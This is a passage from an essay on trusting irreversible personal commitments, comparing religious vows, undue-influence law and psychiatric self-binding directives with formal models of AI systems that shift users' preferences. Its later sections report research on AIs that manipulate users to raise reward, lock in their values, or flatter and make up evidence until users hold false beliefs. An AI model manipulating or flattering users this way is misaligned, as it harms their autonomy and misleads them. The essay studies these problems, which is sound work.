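While philosophers can leave the argument about Ann and Beth open, an abbess, a probate judge or a psychiatrist has to accept or refuse a real person's decision, usually with little evidence and no agreed theory of autonomy. Their rules were not written for chatbots, but they face a similar problem in judging how far to trust a decision that someone sincerely wants others to enforce.

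### Religious vows

A Catholic who joins a religious institute, such as an order of monks or nuns, eventually promises poverty, chastity and obedience for life. The Vatican's *Code of Canon Law* requires at least about four years between joining and making this promise.

The candidate first enters a novitiate, a trial period inside the community, at seventeen or older. Canon 648 sets its length at twelve months to two years, and an absence of more than three months makes the novitiate invalid. Novices can leave at any time while they find out what the life is like and their superiors test their intention and suitability. Novices judged suitable then take temporary vows, at eighteen or older. Canon 655 sets the period of these vows at three to six years, which superiors may extend to nine in total. Canon 658 allows perpetual vows only at twenty-one or older and after at least three years of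 temporary vows.

Canon 657 may be the cleverest part of the scheme. When temporary vows run out, a member can stay only if they freely ask to and are suitable, and otherwise must leave. Nobody needs to argue with them or reopen the question, because the commitment lapses unless they renew it, and by then they know what they give up by keeping it. Tomas's instruction has the opposite default, because the question stays closed as long as he says nothing.

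Under canon 656, a religious profession is invalid if it resulted from force, grave fear or "malice", though IntraText's translation, "deceit", makes better sense. The same grounds invalidate admission to the novitiate, even if it was the superior who was coerced or deceived into admitting the candidate. Canon 630 forbids superiors to induce members to reveal their consciences, which gives members with doubts some privacy from them.

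The rules on property are close to the case of the irrevocable trust. Before their first vows, members hand the management of their goods to anyone they choose but keep ownership. Some institutes require members to renounce everything they own. Under canon 668, members do this just before perpetual vows, and the renunciation takes effect on the day of profession. If Tomas had joined such an institute, he would have owned his savings for about another four years.

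Four years of waiting would not necessarily have helped Tomas, though. Waiting tests a decision only if something could happen in the meantime to change the person's mind. In a novitiate, someone who loved the idea of obedience may find after a year of daily life that they can't stand being told when to eat. Tomas would have learned very little from four more years of nightly praise. His nearest equivalent to a novitiate would be to live for a while as if the money had gone.

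The novitiate also does little to expose candidates to opposing views. The director of novices must be a member in perpetual vows, and novices must spend the novitiate solely on formation. Superiors may call in experts to assess a candidate's health, character and maturity, but only if necessary, and the code doesn't require the candidate to talk to anyone who thinks joining is a mistake. Garnett's complaint about Indoctrination High would apply to a bad novitiate, and the rule against force and deceit wouldn't prohibit it, because the teachers would believe everything they taught.

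The people who judge a candidate's vocation belong to the institute, which gains from admitting members because it receives whatever they earn. But the institute also has to support and live with anyone it admits, so it has reason to turn away people who are joining to escape something.

Release gets harder at each stage. A member can leave freely when temporary vows expire. Leaving before then takes a grave cause and the permission of the institute's head, with the consent of a council. Under the code, members who have taken perpetual vows are not to ask for release except for "the gravest of causes considered before the Lord". The head of the institute forwards the petition with an opinion. Only the Holy See can grant it for institutes under direct papal authority, while the local bishop can also grant it for those under a diocese. A member can also be allowed to live outside for up to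 five years without leaving the institute. Release is therefore possible even after perpetual vows, but a member who has simply changed their mind must persuade someone else to grant it.

### Undue influence

Under canon law, most of the testing happens before the person makes the commitment. Courts usually examine a will or a contract after it has been signed, sometimes when the person who signed it is dead.

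California has one of the more detailed tests. The definition of undue influence in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Welfare and Institutions Code* (2026) is "excessive persuasion" that makes someone act, or refrain from acting, by overcoming their free will, and that results in inequity. The court must consider four factors:

- **The victim's vulnerability.** The examples in Public.Law's *California Welfare and Institutions Code Section 15610.70* include illness, age, emotional distress, isolation and dependency. It also matters whether the influencer knew of the weakness or should have known.
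- **The influencer's apparent authority.** Relatives, carers, lawyers, spiritual advisers and experts can all have it.
- **The tactics.** FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code* lists haste, secrecy, inappropriate times and places, and claims of expertise. The statute also mentions affection, which is unusual in a list of ways to overcome someone's will.
- **The fairness of the result.** A court may consider what the victim lost, what they got in return, and how far the outcome departs from what they had previously intended.

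An older California case shows how tactics can matter even without lies or violence. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), police had arrested Donald Odorizzi, a primary school teacher, on charges of homosexual activity, which was then a crime. He had been questioned, booked and released on bail, and had not slept for some forty hours, when the district superintendent and his school's principal came to his flat. They told him that they had his best interests at heart, that there was no time to see a lawyer, and that the district would dismiss him and publicise the matter if he didn't resign at once. He signed a resignation. The criminal case later collapsed, but the district refused to take him back.

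The appeal court thought the facts Odorizzi alleged didn't amount to duress or fraud but could, if he proved them, amount to undue influence. It listed the usual signs of overpersuasion, among them an odd time or place, insistence on finishing at once, several persuaders against one person, and no outside advisers. A judge can look for any of these without deciding whether a teacher in his position would have been wise to resign.

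Tomas's case shows few of these signs. He took six weeks, he was at home, and nobody rushed him. The praise might count as affection, and the chatbot may have seemed like an expert. It would help to know whether Tomas or the chatbot first suggested the trust, because the statute counts initiating a change in someone's property rights as a possible tactic. The traditional standard for wills is harder to meet, and six weeks of compliments would rarely meet it. Wachtel's *50 State Undue Influence Project* quotes a 2002 California decision that requires pressure on the making of the will itself, "amounting in effect to coercion destroying the testator's free agency".

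The fourth factor, inequity, is awkward because it is substantive. A judge who thinks parents should provide for their children first may find Tomas's trust inequitable, and would then have to find Mara's inequitable too. A judge who admires the gift may find neither inequitable, however Tomas came to make it. Quinn and Heisler (2019) note in *Undue Influence*, a set of training slides, that a judge can find undue influence even if not all four factors are present. But inequity is also part of the definition of undue influence, so it is hard to see how a judge could ignore it.

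Two points count in the law's favour. First, an unfair result is never sufficient proof by itself, so Mara couldn't lose merely because a judge disliked her choice. Second, parts of the fourth factor are less substantive than they look. Comparing the outcome with the person's earlier intentions measures it against their own past, much as a baseline does. By that measure, the trust is a sharp change for Tomas. It may once have been a sharp change for Mara too, but her change came slowly and after a great deal of opposition.

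Asking who gained is also fairly neutral. If a carer ends up with the house after three months' work, a court can find that suspicious without a theory of what people owe their carers. This clue is missing in Tomas's case, because the money goes to the very poor and neither the chatbot nor its maker gets any of it. Comparing what each side gave and received works best for catching swindlers, and Tomas may not have been swindled.

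In a higher-stakes case in 2020, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court recognised a right to end one's own life and to seek help from others in doing so, and its test for a free decision left out fairness altogether. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025) sets out the court's conditions. The person must be able to form a will uninfluenced by an acute mental disorder, know the facts and the alternatives, be free of undue influence, and have a lasting wish. Nobody may judge the person's motives by general values, religious precepts or "considerations of objective rationality". This is about as purely procedural a test as any court is likely to write for an irreversible decision. However, Germany has not yet passed a law on how to apply it, so there is little practical experience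 to draw on. The Netherlands accepts similar requests only if the suffering is unbearable and has no reasonable remedy, so its test also depends on the content of the decision.

### Directives that bind a future patient

A woman with bipolar disorder may know, while she is well, that she will feel wonderful and refuse treatment in her next manic episode. In a *self-binding directive*, she authorises that treatment in advance and tells clinicians to overrule her refusal. Such a directive is often called a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely.

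Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008, with a new version since 2020. The text on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications site, allows anyone aged sixteen or over to make one if they can reasonably assess their interests regarding their care. An independent doctor, or another expert from an approved category, must state in writing whether the person can do this. The patient and the clinician in charge then write down what should trigger compulsory care, what that care may consist of, how long it may last, when it must stop, how long the directive is valid and which relatives to contact. The clinician must tell the patient that a relative or a patients' adviser can help. The patient, the clinician and the medical director all sign.

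Gloeckler and colleagues report that before anyone uses the directive, a judge must also authorise the treatment and a second, independent psychiatrist must review the case. Under the Dutch act, a psychiatrist counts as independent only after at least a year without treating that patient.

Revoking a directive requires the same steps as making one, including the doctor's statement and the signatures. An ill patient therefore can't cancel it just by protesting to the nurse. The directive is meant to bind patients while they are ill but let them change their minds when they are well.

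This differs greatly from Mara's case. A patient who has been through several episodes knows both states of mind and can say which one she trusts. Her directive fits Holton's rule that a resolution should hold when later judgment is likely to be worse. Mara has no reason to think she will be ill when she reconsiders. She may be older, or have met a better argument. An irrevocable trust would still bind her as tightly as if she were confused, and nothing in the psychiatric scheme supports that.

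The capacity check wouldn't help much with Tomas either. An independent doctor would find a sober adult who understands what a trust is, what he is giving up and why. Capacity is the ability to make a decision of a certain kind, and skilful flattery can sway someone without impairing it.

### What patients think of being bound

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) draws on an online survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list of 20,134 people in late 2017. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed the survey, 77 per cent said it was definitely or probably a good idea to have a statement saying that a care plan should stand even if the person no longer agreed with it during an episode.

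The researchers analysed 565 written explanations, of which 82 per cent came from supporters. This figure is higher because undecided people were much less likely to explain their views, not because opinion had shifted. Most of the people who wrote explanations had been in hospital for their mental health, and about a third had been there against their will.

Among the supporters, 89 per cent gave distorted thinking during illness as a reason. They described a definite change rather than a gradual one. One wrote that they became a different person when depressed, and wanted to die only then. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment sooner. So most supporters were making a claim about which of their states of mind represented their own wishes, much like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, but they also proposed to act on that claim in advance.

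Sixty-five people rejected the idea. About half of them raised practical worries, such as a plan going out of date without anyone changing it. Two-fifths said their thinking when ill was still valid, and the same proportion feared for their rights or dignity. One described mania as a happy and productive time when they moved their life on in important ways, and expected that no psychiatrist would believe this. That person doesn't regard the well self as the only real one, and there is no obvious way to prove them wrong with a procedural test.

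Only four of the 565 respondents worried about undue influence from family, clinicians or others. Gergel and colleagues take this as evidence that outsiders exaggerate how vulnerable these patients are. It may be, but people controlled by a relative are not the most likely to say so in a survey, and some wouldn't know. One respondent who rejected directives did mention a very controlling family and the fear of being committed to something forever. The response rate was also only 5.6 per cent, counting carers, and the question began by telling people that some thought such statements were a good idea. The 82 per cent figure is therefore little guide to how many patients in general want this option, though it is good evidence that many do. *Why have I not been told about this?*, an earlier paper on the same survey, found that interest in self-binding was associated with trust in mental health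 services, as one would expect if people are deciding whom to give power over them.

Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues later interviewed seven Dutch patients who had a self-binding directive, thirteen professionals and a policy expert (*Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, 2023). Most patients and professionals named greater autonomy as the main benefit. The policy expert said that just having a directive gave some patients enough peace of mind to continue treatment voluntarily.

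Most of the problems they described were in applying the directives. One patient's directive said a bit of excitement was still all right, and she found it hard to tell where that ended and early mania began. Another patient's sister rang to say that things were going badly, but the staff replied that they had seen the patient the day before and nothing was wrong. Within weeks it was clear that the sister had been right. In a third case, ward staff only learned after a week that a directive existed.

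A psychologist recalled a patient with an intellectual disability whose partner did not have one. The psychologist thought that the partner and the professionals should each monitor the other's influence over the document. This is a sensible precaution because a partner and professionals seldom favor the same wrong choice.

The interviewees rarely raised the worries common in ethics journals, such as the impossibility of allowing for a change of mind. But they had chosen to make directives or helped to write them, so their answers are not enough to support van Melle and colleagues' suggestion that those worries don't apply in practice. The researchers warn about this selection themselves. An international team later went further and concluded, after a review of the arguments and interviews in several countries, that the benefits of directives clearly outweigh the risks, according to Ruhr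 University Bochum (2023).

Few Dutch patients have a directive, partly because of the safeguards. Legal authorisation can take more than four weeks, according to a three-country comparison also called *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, while a patient can fall seriously ill within days. *Choosing to limit choice* had argued in 2012 that too many detailed rules threaten to undermine patients' power over their care. The Dutch government's draft law, *Voorstel van wet*, would let the clinician start the treatment in the directive once someone has applied to the judge, without waiting for the ruling. Ministers sent the draft to the Hoge Raad, the Dutch supreme court, for advice in May 2025.

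### Comparing the safeguards

| | Catholic vows | Undue influence in California | Dutch self-binding directives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | About four years before perpetual vows | None, but haste is evidence against the influencer | No fixed wait before signing; authorisation can take weeks |
| Independent interview | None, unless superiors call in experts | None before signing | Doctor at drafting, psychiatrist before use |
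| Screening for threats | Force, grave fear or deceit makes vows invalid | Court examines tactics afterwards | No separate check at drafting |
| Who benefits | Institute gains the member's earnings | Court compares what each side gained | The patient, if it works as planned |
| Route back | Lapse of temporary vows; later, permission from the Holy See or a bishop | Court can undo the transaction | Revocation by the same steps as making it |

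Independent advice offers a way round Weimer's problem of who decides which objections call for a review. An adviser of Tomas's own choosing can raise whatever seems worth raising, including the content of the decision. Whoever has to accept the decision then needs to check only that the conversation took place, so the test doesn't depend on that content. This could work for an AI too, if the adviser were someone other than the AI.

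It is hard even to define an error rate for these practices. The number of people who leave religious life doesn't measure how many vows were bad, because someone can vow freely at twenty-one and regret it at forty, while someone whose mother pushed her into the convent may stay until she dies. Court judgments cover only the transactions that somebody contested, and there is usually no better evidence than the trial itself for checking the verdict. The surveys and interviews on directives record what people think of being bound, but not how often clinicians bound someone who had genuinely changed their mind, or how often a relative had really written the instructions.

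Cases that never reach a court may be the more serious gap. Quinn and Heisler report that a study called for a screening tool for adult protective services, whose staff tend to see undue influence before other professionals do. *Undoing Undue Influence* (Nerenberg, 2021) reproduces a newspaper story about a minister at a Lake Tahoe wedding chapel who married a man of 48 to a woman of 93 who could barely stand without help. The minister had a gut feeling that something was wrong but went ahead, and afterwards he couldn't stop thinking about it.

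## Formal models of an AI that changes what people want

Judges and psychiatrists can decide case by case, but people who train AI systems have to specify a system's goal in advance. They usually do this with a reward, a number that is higher when the user gets more of what they want. Training makes behaviour that receives a high reward more common. Most methods assume that what the user wants doesn't change.

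Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examined what happens when people's preferences change and an AI can influence them. In their opening example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. The assistant can't obey both instructions, and it may have caused the change itself. If training rewarded it for her future satisfaction, it could learn that soothing her worries about her health earns more reward than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up truly satisfied, but her earlier self might have been horrified.

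Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choices. At each step the world is in some state, the AI acts, the world moves to a new state with certain probabilities, and the AI receives a reward. Their model adds the person's *cognitive state*, which covers anything that affects how the person would rate the AI's actions, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own full set of ratings, and the AI's actions can move the person from one cognitive state to another.

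A *policy* is a rule for what the AI does in every circumstance. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if there is no single policy that the person would rate best in every cognitive state they could reach. Somebody then has to choose which state's ratings count. Tomas's case is normatively ambiguous because before the six weeks he would have given a very low rating to an assistant that gave away his savings, and now he gives a very low rating to one that refuses to.

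### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he goes back to his old self if the AI later does nothing. The ratings for each step are as follows.

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he naturally is | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

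The natural Bob never wants to see this material, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, whereas the converted Bob always wants to see it, even if he were to stop being one. No policy is best for both, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the AI maximises Bob's total satisfaction, with each step rated by Bob as he is at that moment. Doing nothing scores 10 a step. Converting him scores −100 on the first step, which the natural Bob rates, and 100 on every step after that. Over two steps, conversion totals 0 and doing nothing totals 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, and over ten they are 800 and 100. So an AI that plans over three or more steps will convert Bob, although he starts out hating the idea.

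Accepting this result because Bob later gets a lot of real pleasure means assuming that one Bob's −100 and another Bob's 100 are on the same scale, which philosophers and economists dispute. Someone could also object that if conversion were really so bad, the natural Bob should have rated it much lower, in proportion to the time at stake. Carroll and colleagues answer that the converted Bob could then raise his ratings too, and the two would keep adjusting their ratings without end.

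They also prove a more general result about cases where the AI can change a person once and the person can't change back. If the average satisfaction available after the change is higher than the best available without it, an AI that maximises satisfaction as the person feels it will always make the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. This result is a good fit for closure, because a person who has closed a question may well be easier to satisfy than one who is still worrying about it. If so, an AI trained this way has a reason to get questions closed, whatever the answers are.

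Making the AI plan less far ahead would save Bob but cause other problems. In another of the paper's examples, a recommender system can offer news or clickbait. Clickbait earns more at first but leaves the user disillusioned. A system that looks only one step ahead chooses clickbait every time, while one that plans further ahead mostly avoids it.

### Serving the values a person starts with

An alternative is to rate everything by the values the person had at the start, so that the AI gains nothing by changing them. This protects Bob if he starts with his natural values. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his values, it will keep showing him conspiracy material. If he drifts back to his old self and asks it to stop, it will convert him again, because only his starting values count. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. The term refers to an AI keeping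 one person in a state they would otherwise have left, not to the lock-in of a whole society's values. Asking Bob about his values every few months might not help, because while he is locked in he will say he wants to stay as he is.

This objective still leaves an AI some reasons to change people. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he knows it may not make him happy. Once he is a poet, he dislikes it. An AI that serves his original ambition will push him to become a poet and keep him one, even though he then rates each step of that life at −10.

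Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, studied a milder form of lock-in, in which an assistant keeps an up-to-date record of its user's values and still slows their change. In their simplest version, $V$ stands for the user's values, $M$ for the assistant's record of them, and $E$ for the values that would best suit current social conditions:

$$\dot V = \alpha\,(M - V) + w\,(E - V), \qquad \dot M = \lambda\,(V - M)$$

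The dots mean rates of change. The assistant pulls the user towards its record with strength $\alpha$, experience pulls the user towards current conditions with strength $w$, and the record moves towards the user at rate $\lambda$. If conditions drift at a steady speed, the user ends up behind them by that speed times $(\alpha + \lambda)/(\lambda w)$. With the default settings ($\alpha$ and $\lambda$ both 0.1, $w$ 0.05), the user is 40 steps behind, compared with 20 if the assistant had no pull.

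The record is always slightly out of date, so a more faithful and persuasive assistant holds its user back more. In a simulation of a sudden large change in conditions, people recovered quickly if their assistants had a weak pull on them but got stuck if the pull was strong. Those who got stuck also kept using their assistants heavily, because people in this model judge an assistant by how well it matches them. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Flattery hides any mismatch, which makes the trap harder to escape.

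Telling an assistant that a question is settled for good amounts to setting $\lambda$ to zero for that question. The formula then has no finite answer, and the user keeps falling further behind, but only if the assistant keeps pulling. An assistant that obeys Mara by keeping quiet has an $\alpha$ close to zero on this subject and does her little harm. One that keeps reminding her of what she decided could hold her in place for years.

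The model is less useful for judging whether she should move. It treats any distance from $E$ as a loss, which assumes that some values suit the times better than others. A procedural test can't make that assumption. Tomašev and colleagues say they are not making an ethical recommendation, and they note that resisting social change can be a moral duty.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) applies a similar idea to whole populations. AI models learn people's beliefs from data, repeat those beliefs to people, and learn them again from what people then write. The paper's Bayesian model formalises the hypothesis that this loop eventually leads a population to converge on false beliefs. People who stopped deliberating about a question early could then find, years later, that hardly anyone around them was arguing the other side.

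### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives an AI could have when people's values change. None of the objectives does well in all of the paper's examples.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Converts Bob |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converts Bob even when planning a single step |
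| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks values in, and makes Derek a miserable poet |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Can't help people improve on that course, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI must leave their values to develop as they would have without it | Often leaves the AI with nothing it may do |
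| Myopic reward | The person's now, for one step only | Chooses clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | Those of one state that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick, and serving those values can lead the person away from them |
| ParetoUD | Those of every state the person could reach | Often permits only inaction |

Some of these resemble methods already in use. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to real-time reward. Chatbots are usually trained by having people compare finished answers, which comes close to final reward. Carroll and colleagues think this may help explain why chatbots flatter people, since a chatbot can earn a good rating by winning over the rater. These matches depend on simplifying assumptions.

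ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, is named for Pareto efficiency and "unambiguous desirability". A policy is unambiguously desirable if every reachable version of the person would rate it at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. Among these policies, the AI picks one that it can't improve for any version without making it worse for another. This permits influence that every version agrees is good, such as teaching a pupil who wants to learn and will be glad to have learned. But the natural Bob objects to any exposure to conspiracy theories, so the AI is never allowed to show Bob one, even though the converted Bob would have loved it.

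The rule forbids Tomas's trust because, before the chatbot, he would have rated it worse than doing nothing. It also forbids Mara's trust if her younger self counts, and she would find it strange that a person she stopped being years ago can veto her plans. "Doing nothing" also means different things for her two requests. It means refusing her the trust, but complying with her instruction never to raise the subject.

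### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues then give another example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she rates being left alone at 10 and being nudged at −100. A nudge makes her energetic, and she then rates being nudged at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the trainer stops nudging her, she becomes tired again.

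Most people think the AI should leave Bob alone, and many will think it should nudge Diana, because her energetic self seems to represent her better. Others will call the nudging paternalistic. But the payoffs in the two cases are identical, so any rule that uses only the mathematical structure will treat Bob and Diana alike. If they should be treated differently, an AI that may face either case and follows such a rule will be wrong about at least one of them.

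This result is the most important one here for judging closure. Mara and Tomas could also have identical tables of ratings, since each once rated giving everything to strangers as terrible and now rates it as right. Someone who reads only the ratings can describe both changes as growth or both as manipulation.

One objection is that the model has a single action called "influence", whether the AI argues, flatters or lies, and a richer description could separate these. Carroll and colleagues accept that the result depends partly on an incomplete description, but they doubt that anyone could collect everything relevant in practice. They also list a limitation relevant to both Frankfurt's and Christman's theories. A person in the model can rate the AI's actions but can't directly rate a move from one set of values to another. Bob can't say that he would mind being converted by videos but not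 by a good argument. A formalism that let him say so would be closer to a theory of autonomy, but someone would have to decide what counts as a good argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

Another response is to stop relying on people's actual preferences. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes an AI that protects people's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, partly because their goals change and nobody can identify them with certainty. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops the same approach. Such an AI would have no reason to convert Bob merely to make him easier to please. But an irrevocable trust reduces what its maker can do later, so this objective penalizes Mara's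 trust as heavily as Tomas's, at least with respect to the giver's own power. The restrictions on binding commitments that Christiano leaned towards are similar in this respect.

### Limits on how far an AI may move someone

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think Carroll and colleagues should have gone further. Inaction always passes the ParetoUD test, so they expect the test to recommend inaction in most real cases, which is little use for an AI that will influence people anyway. They want designers to say openly which kinds of influence are acceptable. In their scheme, the AI tries to improve the person's estimated well-being within several constraints, two of which correspond roughly to the hierarchical and historical theories.

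The first constraint is *reflective endorsement*. Let $\tau$ be everything that happened between the person and the AI up to a final time $T$, and $\theta_T$ the person's preferences at that time. The constraint is

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T) < \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

$D_{\text{refl}}$ measures dissatisfaction in hindsight. It is high if the person, judging by their final preferences, would have preferred some readily available change to what happened. The constraint requires it to stay below a tolerance $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$. Kanwal and Tran use a single final moment for simplicity, but mention that one could instead require endorsement over a period.

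The other constraint is *bounded influence*. It compares the person's preferences under the AI's policy $\pi$ with a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_\theta(t;\pi,\pi_0) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta_\theta(t;\pi,\pi_0) \le B, \qquad \Delta_\theta(t;\pi,\pi_0) \le \delta_{\max}\ \text{ for all } t$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the ways things might go, and $d$ is a measure of distance. The gap between the two averages may not exceed $\delta_{\max}$ at any step, and the sum of the gaps may not exceed a budget $B$. Kanwal and Tran intend the limit at each step to control how fast the AI changes someone, but as written it controls how large the gap may be, so an AI could open the whole permitted gap in one evening.

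What counts as influence depends on the baseline. Carroll and colleagues also define influence by comparison with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in others, such as education. They admit that a no-intervention baseline works badly when the person was already heading towards something harmful, such as addiction or violence, because it protects that course from interference.

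### An illustration with closure

The numbers in this illustration are invented. A man has an open question about what he owes to strangers. Once the question is *closed*, it stays closed. In each fortnight that he begins with the question open, his chance of closing it is 50 per cent if he talks to a flattering chatbot, 40 per cent if a talkative friend argues with him, and 30 per cent if he talks to an honest AI that sets out both sides. If nobody discusses the question with him, he never closes it. The table shows how likely he is to have closed the question after two, four and six weeks.

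| | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 6 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Talkative friend | 40% | 64% | 78.4% |
| Honest AI | 30% | 51% | 65.7% |
| Flattering chatbot | 50% | 75% | 87.5% |

The first test is endorsement. We assume that a person who has closed the question would change nothing about how he got there, and that a person who is still deliberating has enough doubts to fail the test. The flattering chatbot then passes 87.5 per cent of the time and the honest AI 65.7 per cent. The easiest way to win someone's final endorsement is to make sure he has finished thinking. Endorsement isn't quite automatic, because a person who has finished could still resent the method, as Christman's pianist hates the teacher. But the test has the same weakness as Frankfurt's satisfaction, because the process being tested also shapes the person's judgement of it.

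If open counts as 0 and closed as 1, the gap that bounded influence measures at each step is the difference between two percentages. Compared with being left alone, the flattering chatbot's gaps add up to 2.125 (0.5 + 0.75 + 0.875) and the honest AI's to 1.467, so a budget of 1 rules out both. If the baseline is the talkative friend, the totals fall to 0.301 for the chatbot and 0.357 for the honest AI, both well under that budget. The honest AI now counts as more influential than the chatbot, because leaving someone undecided for longer than the baseline would is also a departure from it. A budget of 0.33 would therefore permit the chatbot but not the honest AI.

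Closure also makes the total grow without limit, so it eventually exceeds any fixed budget. A man who has closed the question keeps it closed, whereas he would have kept it open if left alone, so every further fortnight adds almost another 1 to the chatbot's score. The same would be true of Mara if an AI had helped to convince her with excellent arguments and then never mentioned the subject again.

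Kanwal and Tran could fairly object that a single number poorly represents someone's preferences, which they see as a layered state that includes urges, goals, identity and values. A fuller description might also record how well the man understands the case against his view. But honest argument would probably change that understanding more than flattery does, moving him even further from where he would have been if nobody had talked to him. The limit measures how far someone has moved. This is useful because a large, sudden gap is a reason to check the transcript, but telling argument from flattery requires reading the transcript itself.

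### A chatbot that only agrees

The illustration relied on the assumption that flattery leads people to treat questions as settled, but it included no mechanism. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a model in which this happens even to someone who updates their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

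In their model, the user starts out 50 per cent sure that some claim is true. In each round, the user states an opinion, the chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence and mentions one, and the user updates their belief. An impartial chatbot picks a piece at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic chatbot says whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user just stated, even if it has to make something up. The researchers ran 10,000 simulated conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often users became at least 99 per cent sure of something false.

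This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened half the time with one that was always sycophantic. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in only a tenth of its replies raised the rate significantly. Limiting the chatbot to true statements helped but didn't solve the problem, because it could still choose which truths to mention. Warning users also helped. They could work out how sycophantic the chatbot was, and they were safest with the most sycophantic chatbots, which they soon recognized. Even with both measures, the rate stayed above normal when at least a fifth of the chatbot's replies were sycophantic.

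So Tomas may have reasoned perfectly well, and even a requirement much stricter than Christman's minimal rationality might not rule out what happened to him. Although the simulated claim is factual and Tomas's question is moral, *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a fault that applies to both. A chatbot that draws its examples from the user's own hypothesis makes the user more confident without providing new information about the world.

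The sycophantic chatbot in this model isn't trying to convince anyone of anything, which makes it hard to classify under several definitions. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) counts a preference shift as a "manipulation externality" only if another agent induces it strategically, so on a strict reading this chatbot doesn't qualify. Carroll and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately include accidental side effects in their definition of influence. Kanwal and Tran's formula can miss the chatbot's effect entirely because it compares averages. If sycophancy makes half the users certain that a claim is true and the other half certain that it is false, their average belief is still 50 per cent, the same as if they had never talked to the chatbot. If the preference state were simply this belief, the measured influence would be zero.

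Another of Kanwal and Tran's constraints, *epistemic integrity*, fits Tomas's case better. Under it, the AI must not be expected to increase the error in any factual belief that shapes a person's preferences. They exclude moral disagreement. Tomas's belief that the chatbot praised his answer because the answer was good is factual and probably shaped what he now wants, and every evening of praise strengthened it. Anyone with access to the chatbot could test that belief by defending the opposite view for a few evenings and seeing whether the chatbot praised that view just as much, though this wouldn't show how much the praise had mattered to Tomas.

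## Experiments on shifting choices and closing minds

Unlike real people, the simulated users in Chandra and colleagues' work reason perfectly. Researchers can study how real people respond to influence by randomly assigning them to different advisers. The people who get an honest adviser provide the baseline that Tomas's case lacks, though only for the group as a whole. Some older experiments without AI are also relevant, because they help show how reliable Tomas's answer would be if an assistant asked whether he stands behind his decision.

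### Defending an answer one never gave

Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden have found that people often fail to notice when someone swaps their choice for a different one, and will then give reasons for the choice they didn't make. They call this *choice blindness*. They showed it with jam and tea before testing it with moral opinions.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, recruited 160 people in a park and asked them to rate twelve moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated statements on issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the state should be forbidden to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism. The clipboard was rigged so that when participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a strip of paper had come away and uncovered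 reversed versions of some statements. The ratings were unchanged, so someone who had strongly agreed with forbidding surveillance now seemed to have strongly agreed with permitting it.

Participants read aloud and explained three of their answers, two of which the trick had reversed. They corrected 47 per cent of the reversed answers, but 69 per cent of participants missed at least one reversal. In at least one case, 53 per cent argued for the opposite of their original view, clearly enough that three independent raters agreed on which side they were taking. The missed reversals moved answers by 4.4 points on average, and people missed 31 per cent of reversals even when their original answer was at the very end of the scale. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at catching reversals, but those who felt strongly about a particular statement were more likely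 to notice when their answer to it had been reversed.

Some participants may have noticed the trick and been too polite to say so. Hall and colleagues tried to make objecting easy by using a form, so that participants could simply say they had marked the wrong box. At the end they asked increasingly pointed questions and counted any late suspicion as a correction. They also considered a harsher conclusion, that an opinion that doesn't withstand the trick was never a real opinion. They were reluctant to accept it because it would mean that half the Swedish population had no real views on the most visible moral issues of the day.

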